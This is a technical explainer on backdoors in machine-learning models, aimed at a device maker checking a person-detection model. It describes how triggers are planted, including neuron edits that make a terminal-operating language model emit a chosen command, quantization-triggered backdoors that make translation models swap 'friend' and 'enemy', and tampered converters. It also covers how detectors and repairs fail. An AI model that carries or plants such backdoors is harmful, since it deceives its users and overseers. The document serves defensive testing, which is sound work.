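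The trigger seems to register early in the network, at least in language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on models with known triggers. Simple classifiers that used the numbers passing between layers could usually detect when a trigger had activated the backdoor, and they mostly stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers. If image models behave similarly, a device maker that retrains only the last few layers keeps the part that responds to the trigger.

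In *BadNets*, the trigger still caused errors after the model was retrained for Swedish signs, but the attacker could no longer choose the wrong answer. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced *latent* backdoors, which overcome that limit. The attacker guesses a class that a later user will add, such as a particular person's face, and trains the public model to link the trigger to it. The attacker then removes that class from the final layer, so the trigger cannot produce that answer in the public model. When a user adds the class and fine-tunes the model, the trigger starts to work. The maker should therefore test its own source model as well as the download.

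### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that targets users who adapt a model by visual prompt learning. These users keep the model's weights fixed and learn a pattern of pixels, such as a border, that they add to every picture to steer the model toward a new task. The trigger, a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, works only when the picture also contains the learned pattern.

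After adaptation, ResNet50, a common image network, classified pictures containing the trigger as the attacker's class 98.66% of the time, compared with 12.44% for a clean version. In a test without the learned pattern, the rate was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model.

Ordinary accuracy scores contained some clues. ResNet50's accuracy on its original task fell from 76.15% to 72.03%, which a user could notice by repeating the developer's published test. Its accuracy on the new task rose from 51.58% to 91.04% because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Few users would see this improvement as a problem, but it suggests that somebody trained the model on more data than the developer declared.

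The attack on Yang and colleagues' models assumed that the weights stay frozen, but the camera maker changes them when it adapts a model. The attack also assumed that users match old classes to new ones as the provider recommends. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports no known use outside the laboratory. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) is closer to the maker's situation because it describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates in image encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use.

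### Altering a finished model

An attacker can also add a backdoor without poisoned data or ordinary training. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that operates a computer terminal. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration with ten neurons.

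Each neuron in that layer takes an input $h$ and computes

$$a_n(h) = \mathrm{silu}(g_n \cdot h)\,(u_n \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It then adds $a_n(h)\,d_n$ to the model's running result, where $g_n$, $u_n$ and $d_n$ are learned weights. The silu function gives about 10 for an input of 10 but about −0.0005 for an input of −10, so it can switch a neuron on or almost completely off. The researchers chose neurons that hardly affected ordinary answers and set each one to switch on only after the trigger. Each neuron then pushed the model toward one token of a command, which was a harmless print instruction in the main tests.

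With only 23 example sessions, the altered model predicted the whole command in 98.8% of triggered sessions and in none of 2,169 ordinary ones. The researchers used recorded sessions and supplied the earlier tokens of the command at each step, so the rate could differ for an agent working on its own. Altered versions of a larger model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that a buyer would probably attribute to chance.

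A small person detector may have fewer idle neurons for an attacker to take over, but the attacker would need it to produce only one wrong answer instead of a command of several tokens. If someone makes such an edit after the developer has signed the model, the signature check fails. The edit is harder to detect in a model sold as a fine-tuned descendant, because its weights should differ from the parent's. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while their edit changes a few neurons a lot. The maker can subtract the declared parent's weights and look for neurons that changed much more than the rest.

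### Triggers in front of a real camera

Many backdoor experiments add the trigger by editing an image file, but to attack a camera, somebody has to put an object in front of the lens. *DETOUR* (2026) explains that a trigger can fail if the light, printing or material changes, or if something partly covers it.

*BadDet+* (2026) cites work by Doan and colleagues, who found that attacks with artificial triggers carried over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. They improved the attack by training with images of real triggers. So if a pasted-on sticker fails in the maker's test, a better-prepared attacker might still succeed. *MOBA* (2025) evaluated physical triggers, including "Baby on Board" signs, in different positions and at different distances, using about 500 paired recordings from a camera and a laser distance sensor.

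Some triggers involve no sticker. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes attacks triggered by an object turned to a certain angle or by a combination of objects. The TrojAI report includes an image model with 16 planted triggers. Small patches worked 92% to 98% of the time, but everyday objects such as a fork or a chair worked only 18% to 43%.

A trigger that works 40% of the time may still be useful to an attacker, depending on the product. An attacker who wants to fool a doorbell's face recognition needs only one success, and five attempts give a 92% chance of that if each attempt is independent. Under the same assumption, the chance of staying hidden from a yard camera in all five of five pictures is about 1%, because the trigger has to work every time.

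The maker should print a range of likely triggers and film them with its own camera, by day and at night. If the device listens, the maker should play sounds through a loudspeaker, because echo, noise and the microphone can distort them. But it can't try every possible trigger, so it also needs tests that don't start from a known one.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, searches for the smallest change that would force each possible answer. As Pandey and Ye write it, the problem for answer $k$ is

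$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \lVert m \odot \delta \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta\big) = k \;\text{ for all } x$$

The mask $m$ marks which pixels to replace, $\delta$ is the pattern that replaces them, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. We minimise the total size of the pattern. It usually takes a large pattern to make a clean model classify every picture as a cat. If an attacker has planted a small trigger for "cat", a small pattern is enough.

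The program then checks whether any answer needs an unusually small pattern. Let $L_k$ be the size found for answer $k$, $M$ the median of these sizes, and MAD the median distance from $M$. The anomaly index is

$$A_k = \frac{|L_k - M|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}$$

and the program flags an answer if its pattern is smaller than the median and $A_k$ is above 2. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose ten answers need patterns of size 20, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100 and the MAD is 5, so the pattern of size 20 scores 10.8. None of the others scores above 1.4.

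This rule can't work for a detector with only two answers. With two sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Both answers therefore score $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, however small one pattern is. If a camera maker ran Neural Cleanse in this form on a "person" or "no person" model, the model would always pass. The maker would have to train several clean detectors of the same design and compare the model's pattern sizes with theirs.

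Searching a model for hidden triggers requires access to its weights, some clean images and a lot of computing time. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Neural Cleanse works well on patches but can miss triggers spread across the image, such as a faint overlay or a slight warp. Newer tools, including FeatureRE and UNICORN, also search the model's internal features. Reese and colleagues warn that this kind of search can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer.

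An image encoder outputs numbers rather than answers that can be tested, so the DECREE tool looks for a patch that makes the encoder produce nearly the same numbers for every picture. *Poison-then-Hide* describes a version that flags the encoder if a patch covering less than 10% of the picture has this effect.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors in all six BadBone models that Yang and colleagues tested, with scores between 1.03 and 1.45. The models had already been adapted, so the trigger alone was enough to activate the backdoor. Dormancy therefore can't explain these results, although Help Net Security points out that the backdoor is dormant when users scan a model before adapting it. Three of the models had backdoors that caused various wrong answers instead of a single chosen one, which Neural Cleanse isn't designed to find. The other three misses are more worrying, because a small white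 square that causes one chosen wrong answer is the kind of trigger it should find.

Even a successfully reconstructed trigger can be hard to interpret. In a competition covered by the TrojAI report, people tried to recognise triggers from reconstructed images. With one method, 92% of them recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple.

### Looking at activity inside the network

Activation clustering can help screen training pictures, but if the maker has only the finished model and clean pictures, there is no poisoned group to find.

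A method called ABS needs only clean pictures and access to the network. It raises the output of individual neurons and checks whether any of them pushes many different pictures toward the same answer. If one does, ABS tries to build a trigger that activates that neuron. The method works only if very few neurons carry the backdoor, so an attacker can try to avoid detection by spreading it over many. ABS also failed to flag any of the six BadBone models. Its public version supports only one set of small test images, so the camera maker would have to adapt it.

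Another approach is to look for neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since a backdoor might be using them. Pandey and Ye flagged a model if more than 0.1% of its neurons were inactive. That threshold could produce many false alarms. Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 neurons, roughly 1% of one layer, in an unaltered language model and barely changed its predictions. They measured the neurons' effect on predictions instead of their activity, but the result suggests that inactive neurons are common in clean models too.

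### Disturbing the input

STRIP tests a picture instead of a model. It blends the picture with many random clean ones and checks how much the model's answers vary. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability of answer $k$ for blend $i$, the average uncertainty over $N$ blends is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{ik}\log_2 p_{ik}$$

STRIP blends an input picture with other pictures and treats very low uncertainty in the model's answers as suspicious. A normal picture should become ambiguous when blended. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. A strong trigger can force the same answer in every blend, and with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits.

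To use STRIP, the maker needs only the model's probabilities and some clean pictures, not the weights. But if no test picture contains the trigger, STRIP has nothing to detect, so it is better suited to checking pictures as they arrive. It can also fail if blending destroys the trigger, or if the trigger works only on certain scenes.

A clearly visible person might remain visible in most blends, so low uncertainty could be normal when a person detector answers "person". A picture that still gives "no person" after blending with pictures of people is much more suspicious, so the maker should set separate limits for the two answers. With 100 blends per picture, the check would take about 2.1 seconds on STMicroelectronics' accelerated chip and three minutes on the slower one, so a camera could run it only occasionally.

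### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

The maker can also build many clean and backdoored models and train a classifier to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues tested one such tool, MNTD, by training 50 classifiers on 200 models of each type. Almost all 50 flagged the two BadBone versions of the large network BiT-M-RN50, but between 2% and 40% flagged the four versions from the smaller ResNet family. The results cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how often the classifiers would flag a clean one.

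Some of these classifiers read the weights directly, while MNTD uses only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. Either way, the maker has to guess what kind of backdoor the attacker would use. But training a small detector many times takes little compute, so this approach is more realistic for a camera maker than for a buyer of large language models.

Zeng and colleagues trained a detector to find their own neuron edits from measurements such as the size of each neuron's weights. It caught 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). It didn't need the original weights for comparison. But all the altered models came from the same attack on the same three base models, so the detector might do much worse on a different attack.

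They also asked two general-purpose AI models to inspect the weights. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the altered models and called none of them clean, but gave no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but also cleared 41% of the altered ones. Astra was therefore of little use for confirming that a model was clean, and a pass from Opus was weak evidence that it was.

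### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the TrojAI programme, which started in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Research teams submitted detectors, and test staff ran them on models the teams hadn't examined. The main score was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

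| Type of model | Best AUC from trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020 and 2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors, 2022 and 2023 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many backdoored models. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.96 finds about 80% of backdoored models when it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. With an AUC of 0.93, it finds about 67% at the same false-alarm rate.

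Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster and worked best on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison. Camera makers can create these comparison models, so weight analysis may suit them better than it suits buyers of large models. Adapting a method from images to text or another kind of data often took a lot of work.

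The perfect score for language models came from backdoors whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When test staff tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, however, weaker triggers had reduced the AUC by less than 0.05 in most cases. A detector that scores well against reliable triggers may still do poorly against an attacker who needs the trigger to work only occasionally.

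BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score, tries to reconstruct both the attacker's desired output and the trigger's effect. In a wider test on 125 language models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also reports better trigger reconstruction than older methods, particularly for a three-token phrase. Neither result shows how well the method would work on a camera's image model.

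A real anomaly can also arise without anyone planting it. The TrojAI teams found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could still use such a shortcut, but a maker that finds one shouldn't accuse the developer of planting it.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors are beyond any practical test. Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde{h}$ one from the attacker's version of the same training. The attacker also holds a secret key that turns an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

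$$\Big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\Big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

Here $D = 1$ means that the test flags the model. Such a test flags backdoored models almost exactly as often as clean ones.

The first of the proof's two versions covers a tester who can only send inputs and read answers. In that case, an attacker can backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. If the signatures can't be forged, nobody without the signing key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

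If the tester can also see the weights and training data, the proof covers only models trained with random Fourier features and certain networks with one hidden layer. The attacker trains them as agreed but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. The proof that the backdoor can't be detected assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. It doesn't cover a deep image network like the maker's, so the paper's statement that detecting backdoors is "impossible" goes further than its results.

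The signature version may also be hard to use through a camera, because it needs exact digital values and sensor noise slightly alters them in every picture. An attacker who can send image files to the device wouldn't have this problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The developer could prove that it trained the model correctly using random numbers supplied by the user, but this takes extra computation and doesn't help with a model that is already trained. Further training may not remove the backdoor, since a signature-based one can survive it. Averaging the answers over several noisy copies of an input can work if the user knows how large the attacker's change is, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

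A later paper offers a stronger defence for some tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate it with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gets 15% of inputs wrong. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The $u$ cancels out, so the result is $x+y$ if all three calls are correct. If the errors are independent, all three are correct at least $0.85^3$, or 61%, of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes a wrong final answer very unlikely. An attacker who corrupts the answer for one particular $x$ and $y$ gains little, because the user asks about random inputs instead.

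The paper proves similar results for prediction tasks, provided the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitable mathematical form. These results might apply to a simple sensor that converts a few readings into a temperature. There's no known reason to think that the presence of a person in a photograph has such a form, so the camera maker can't rely on this guarantee.

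### Trying to repair a model

Practical repairs come without such guarantees. Besides fine-tuning on clean pictures, the maker can try pruning, which removes neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor, or distillation, in the hope of copying only the useful behaviour. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

$$F = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0} \times \frac{A_1}{A_0}$$

$S_0$ and $S_1$ are the attack success rates before and after repair, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the accuracies on clean pictures. A perfect repair scores 1, and one that leaves the backdoor untouched scores 0.

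In tests on image classifiers, simple pruning had a fidelity of 0.52 and left clean models with only 51% accuracy. The best method had a fidelity of 0.97 and reduced attack success to 7%. It was trained on 144 backdoored and 144 clean road-sign classifiers, and it might not work against a different kind of backdoor. It corrects the network's internal activity while the model runs, so a camera would need enough capacity for the extra calculations.

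BadBone was harder to repair. Yang and colleagues tried NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images and then trains the original to match the copy's attention patterns. On ResNet50, attack success stayed at about 99%, while accuracy on the new task fell from 91% to 82%, so the fidelity was about zero. CLP, a pruning method, stopped the attack on a smaller network, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52%. Another method, D-BR, left the backdoor in place and reduced accuracy to 14%.

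NAD starts with the backdoored weights, which may be one reason it failed. The camera maker could instead train a small detector from random weights and use the public model only to label clean pictures. The detector could not then directly inherit a dormant unit like the one in the earlier example. This should be safer than repairing the original, though the new detector could still learn mistakes from the public model's labels and may be less accurate.

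Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved. If another suitable model is available, switching to it makes more sense than shipping a repaired one.

### How much a test result changes the odds

Suppose one in 1,000 models like the maker's has a backdoor, and a test finds 80% of them with 5% false alarms. These are roughly the rates that an AUC of 0.96 implies. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore

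$$\frac{80}{80 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.6\%$$

The test passes 20 backdoored models and 94,905 clean ones, so a pass lowers the probability from 0.1% to

$$\frac{20}{20 + 94{,}905} \approx 0.02\%$$

These figures apply to attackers who didn't prepare for the test. Neural Cleanse and many similar tools are public, so an attacker can run them first and release only a model that passes.

| Detection rate, with 5% false alarms | Probability of a backdoor after a pass | Probability after a flag |
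|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 40%, if half the attackers evade the test | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 5%, the same as for clean models | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0%, if every attacker evades the test | 0.105% | 0% |

When the detection rate is zero, a pass very slightly raises the probability that the model is backdoored, because the test rejects some clean models and no backdoored ones. An undetectable backdoor of the kind in the 2022 theorem corresponds to the 5% row, where the test result does not change the probability.

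A second test helps most if it relies on different assumptions from the first. If both tests had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, a flag from each would raise the probability of a backdoor to about 20%. Two versions of Neural Cleanse would probably miss the same triggers and raise the same false alarms, so agreement between them would be much weaker evidence.

The prior of 0.1% is a guess, and a maker with an unsigned model of unknown origin should probably use a higher one. With a prior of 5%, a flag from the 80% test would raise the probability to 46%, and a pass would still leave it at about 1.1%.

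For the yard cameras, even a 1.6% chance of a backdoor is a good reason to use a different model. The expected number of compromised devices was 200 out of 200,000 before the test and is about 3,150 after a flag, assuming the backdoor survives on every camera. The flagged model is probably clean, but switching before release is still cheap.

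## Testing again after the model is compressed and compiled for the device

Even if a detector finds no backdoor in the source model, the file that runs on the 200,000 cameras is still untested, because the maker quantizes and compiles the model after the scan. Both steps change the model's numbers, which usually reduces accuracy slightly and does no other harm. But a backdoor can survive the conversion or appear only because of it, and a compromised conversion tool can add one to a clean model.

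### What rounding does to a model

Simple quantization rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a fixed step $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

If compression rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, a weight of 0.249 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.251 becomes 0.3. Rounding increases the difference between them 50-fold, from 0.002 to 0.1.

The step size $s$ depends on the largest absolute weight and the number of bits $b$. Pandey and Ye use $s = \max|w| / (2^{b-1}-1)$. If the largest absolute weight in a layer is 0.7, the step is $0.7/7 = 0.1$ with 4-bit quantization and $0.7/127 \approx 0.0055$ with 8-bit quantization.

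Rounding errors normally go in both directions and largely cancel out when a unit adds up its inputs, but an attacker can choose weights whose errors all go the same way. For example, a unit might compute $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$ from 100 inputs, where $b$ is now the unit's bias. Each input is 1 when a certain sticker is in view and 0 otherwise. Every weight is 0.251 and the bias is −27.

| Picture | Unit's output in the source model | Unit's output in the device build |
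|---|---|---|
| With the sticker | max(0, 25.1 − 27) = 0 | max(0, 30 − 27) = 3 |
| Without the sticker | max(0, 0 − 27) = 0 | max(0, 0 − 27) = 0 |

If this output lowers the score for "person", the sticker hides people from the camera but not from the source model, so an engineer could test the source model with the same sticker and find nothing wrong.

At 8 bits, rounding can move each weight in this layer by at most 0.0028, so the 100 weights together can shift the total by at most 0.28, compared with up to 5 at 4 bits. This limits an attacker much more, but experiments show that attacks can still work at 8 bits.

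### Backdoors that survive compression

Ordinary backdoors, which already work in the source model, mostly survive 8-bit quantization. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained such backdoors into three image networks on each of two datasets. At 8 bits, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in all six cases.

At 4 bits, the backdoor trigger's success rate ranged from 96% to zero. It was zero in a network that had lost nearly all its accuracy. Another network still classified 45% of ordinary pictures correctly, down from 56% at full precision, but its trigger worked only 4% of the time. Coarse rounding can evidently destroy a backdoor by accident, but a maker can't rely on it to do so.

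Tools for finding backdoors may work less well on compressed models. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye planted one type of backdoor, triggered by a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, in two ResNet-18 networks, one that classified animals and vehicles and one that classified German traffic signs. They ran five defences on each network: Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, spectral signatures, STRIP and a check for inactive neurons.

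At full precision, two of the ten tests detected the backdoor. At 8 bits, none did, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, one test detected it.

The low starting rate limits what this drop can show. Both detections came from Neural Cleanse. The other four defences missed the backdoor at full precision, so the experiment can't show how quantization affects them. Even for Neural Cleanse, two lost detections are weak evidence, because if two detections were spread at random across 20 tests, 10 at each precision, both would be at full precision about 24% of the time.

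The 8-bit models may also have been barely quantized. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts only linear and recurrent layers. ResNet-18 has only one linear layer, at the end, so if they kept the default, nearly the whole network stayed in floating point. That would explain why neither accuracy nor attack success changed by as much as 0.1 percentage points on either dataset. A camera accelerator that handles only integers needs much more thorough conversion.

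Neural Cleanse also failed in an odd way on the 8-bit model for animals and vehicles. It found a pattern of size 27.9 for every class, so the spread between classes was zero and the anomaly index became zero divided by zero. Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which makes the surface being searched uneven. Or the search may not have worked at all, because it needs gradients, and current tools don't directly support gradients on quantized models (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*).

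Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on nine quantized models that they had backdoored themselves, and it flagged seven. Quantization therefore doesn't always defeat Neural Cleanse. After they adapted the triggers to avoid detection, it flagged none.

Pandey and Ye sensibly recommend running detectors before quantization. The camera maker should also make a floating-point copy of the network using the rounded weights. The trigger search can calculate gradients on this copy, which includes any backdoor that depends on weight rounding. The copy won't reproduce effects from the chip or from rounding the values that pass between layers.

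### Backdoors that appear only after compression

Hong and colleagues also retrained clean networks so that the trigger did little at full precision but worked after quantization. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes:

| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
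| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |

A rate near 10% is probably harmless here, because a clean model would score about the same if the count included pictures from the target class.

When compressed to 8 bits, ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.3% to 91.4%, while a clean ResNet18 in the same study lost no accuracy. An unexpected drop of about two points is therefore worth investigating, although many testers would accept it as a normal effect of compression.

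In another attack, which used no trigger, quantizing ResNet18 to 8 bits cut its accuracy on one chosen class from 98.9% to zero and its overall accuracy from 92.5% to 83.2%. Measuring accuracy separately for each class on the device would reveal this.

Retraining the entire network on a small part of the original training data removed the backdoor. That makes sense because the weights can be close to a rounding boundary. In the sticker example, a change of just over 0.001 makes each weight round down instead of up. But random noise the size of the rounding errors did not remove the backdoor, so the camera maker can't assume that any small change to the weights will remove it.

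Retraining only the last layer was also not enough to remove the backdoor. Hong and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on one dataset and replaced its last layer to suit another dataset. After quantization, the new model classified 70% of triggered pictures as birds, though the attacker had chosen a different class. Full fine-tuning on the maker's 50,000 pictures therefore offers some protection, but freezing the early layers could preserve the backdoor.

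Pandey and Ye cite work by Tian and colleagues on backdoors that activate when a model is pruned rather than quantized. A maker that removes weights to save memory should test the pruned model too.

### The same model in different converters

A backdoor that works after one kind of quantization may fail after another. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) studied how well such attacks transfer. The attacks are possible because rounding maps many source weights to the same value. With a step of 0.1, for example, everything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can train a harmful model, then retrain it to behave normally while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. Quantizing the retrained model makes it harmful again.

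Dardini and colleagues tried this on four language models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters. Two of them translated military messages from English to Ukrainian, and the attack swapped words for friend and enemy. At 16-bit precision, neither model swapped any of the words in 1,000 test messages. The researchers designed the attack for one 8-bit converter and then tried the same source models in three 4-bit formats:

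| Translation model | 8-bit, the attack's target | NF4 | INT4 and FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 83.99% of words swapped | 46.33% | 5.12% |
| M2M100 | 86.44% | 5.46% | about 6% |

For NLLB-200, the attack was nine times as successful in one of the three 4-bit formats as in the others. The formats place their rounding boundaries differently, so a weight that stays inside its range in one format can cross a boundary in another. The other two models summarised political news. After 8-bit conversion their summaries leaned to the right, as the attacker intended, but this slant disappeared under NF4.

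The rates could vary a good deal. In another experiment, NLLB-200 swapped only 55.96% of the words at 8 bits. The test messages came from templates, so the pattern may have been easier to learn than it would be in real communications. The attack also lowered translation scores at full precision by five to six points on a scale of 100.

Using a different converter is not a reliable defence, because a variant of the attack raised NLLB-200's rate under NF4 from 46.33% to 71.75%. One source model can also produce a clean build for one chip and a backdoored build for another. The camera maker therefore needs to test the build for every chip, even when all the cameras share the same training pictures and weights.

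### When the conversion tool adds the backdoor

Converters usually round each weight to the nearest step, but they do not have to. A converter could round a weight of 0.249 to 0.3 instead of 0.2, for an error of 0.051 instead of 0.049. Some legitimate converters do this for selected weights because it improves accuracy. QURA, an attack built by Chen and colleagues, adds a backdoor to a clean model through these rounding choices alone.

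The attacker tampers with the conversion software and needs no part in the training. The software uses the small sample of unlabelled pictures that the customer provides for calibration, 512 or 1,024 in these experiments. Chen and colleagues tested QURA on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and on ViT, an image network with a transformer design like that of a language model. They compared each result with ordinary quantization:

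| Network and dataset | Trigger works at 4 bits | Accuracy change at 4 bits | Trigger works at 8 bits | Accuracy change at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88% | −0.2 points | 35% | −3.2 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 78% | +0.4 | 95% | −32.9 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 100% | −0.9 | 84% | −0.4 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 100% | +0.9 | 99% | −0.3 |

At 8 bits, the attack on ResNet-18 either was unreliable or reduced accuracy so much that any accuracy test would reveal it. ViT was vulnerable at both settings. Chen and colleagues also attacked BERT, a language model, on six text tasks, and at 8 bits the trigger worked at least 94% of the time on four of them. The camera's detector runs at 8 bits, but that alone doesn't make it safe, because VGG-16 is also a convolutional network and lost hardly any accuracy when attacked.

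Since the camera maker has the source model, it can check the converter's work weight by weight. Ordinary rounding never produces an error larger than half a step, so the maker can look for weights where

$$|\hat{w} - w| > \frac{s}{2}$$

A weight of 0.249 that became 0.3 would fail this check. The maker has to apply the check after any legitimate rescaling of the layers and allow for weights outside the converter's range. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar comparison with the errors from normal quantization.

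Large rounding errors don't prove an attack, because the converter may round some weights away from the nearest value to preserve accuracy. The device maker can ask the supplier whether the converter does this, then repeat the conversion on another computer with a verified copy of the official converter. If the official copy contains the malicious code, both conversions will match, so comparing against an independent converter is a stronger test.

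The check also doesn't work if the maker can't read the converted weights. Axis describes two chips for which the compiler quantizes the model automatically, so the maker may have only a compiled file. It can ask the chip supplier for a report of the rounded weights and steps. Otherwise, it can only test how the compiled model behaves when it runs.

### Defences that change the rounding

If a backdoor depends on rounding, different rounding may disable it. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces EFRAP, a defence that rounds some weights away from the nearest step. EFRAP picks weights that seem important to the backdoor and tries to preserve what each layer computes on clean inputs. *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a second defence, LAC, which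 adjusts the quantized model so that the values inside each layer stay closer to those of the full-precision model.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, compared both with their own method, QVec, which changes the source weights before quantization:

$$w' = w - \alpha(\hat{w} - w)$$

This pushes each weight a little in the direction opposite to its rounding error. In the sticker example, $w$ is 0.251 and $\hat{w}$ is 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the corrected weight is $0.251 - 0.1 \times 0.049$, or 0.2461, which rounds to 0.2. The unit now receives 20 − 27 on a picture with the sticker, so it stays at zero. At this setting, only weights with a rounding error above about 0.045 round to a different value than before.

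Yang and colleagues tested two attacks, Qu-ANTI-zation and one that other researchers had designed for language models. Across six 8-bit tests with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, the trigger worked over 96% of the time without a defence. EFRAP reduced this to below 7% in every test, with little loss of accuracy. QVec reduced it by a similar amount, to at most 5.2%.

The results at 4 bits were less consistent. In five of the six tests EFRAP kept attack success below 6%, but in the sixth the trigger still worked 39% of the time, and accuracy fell from 33% to 20%. LAC gave nearly the same result on that test, while with QVec the attack succeeded 13% of the time and accuracy was 31%.

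QVec's figures may overstate how well it would work for the camera maker. The published procedure is to try several values of $\alpha$, discard those that reduce accuracy too much and pick the one with the lowest attack success. The camera maker can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger, so it might choose a worse value.

None of these methods protects a maker whose converter is malicious. They also offer little against a backdoor that already works at full precision. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) says that defences built for backdoors that depend on quantization are hard to extend to traditional backdoors. A maker that can retrain its whole detector should probably retrain it first and keep these methods for models it can't retrain. EFRAP requires control over rounding, which a chip supplier's closed compiler may not allow.

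### When part of the backdoor is in the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that no examination of the model can fully expose. The attacker slightly changes up to three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is present. The model itself still gives the right answer, but the attacker has also added a small circuit to the chip that monitors those neurons and raises the score of the attacker's chosen class when their values jump.

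The researchers tested this with three kinds of image network on four datasets. The models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of pictures containing the trigger on unaltered hardware, compared with 93% to 100% on the altered chip. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 2.8 percentage points.

Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which ran on the model alone, detected nothing. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that causes wrong answers, and no pattern does so until the model runs on the altered chip. Fine-tuning didn't help because the software model already answered correctly on triggered pictures. STRIP ran on the complete device but still failed to separate triggered pictures from clean ones.

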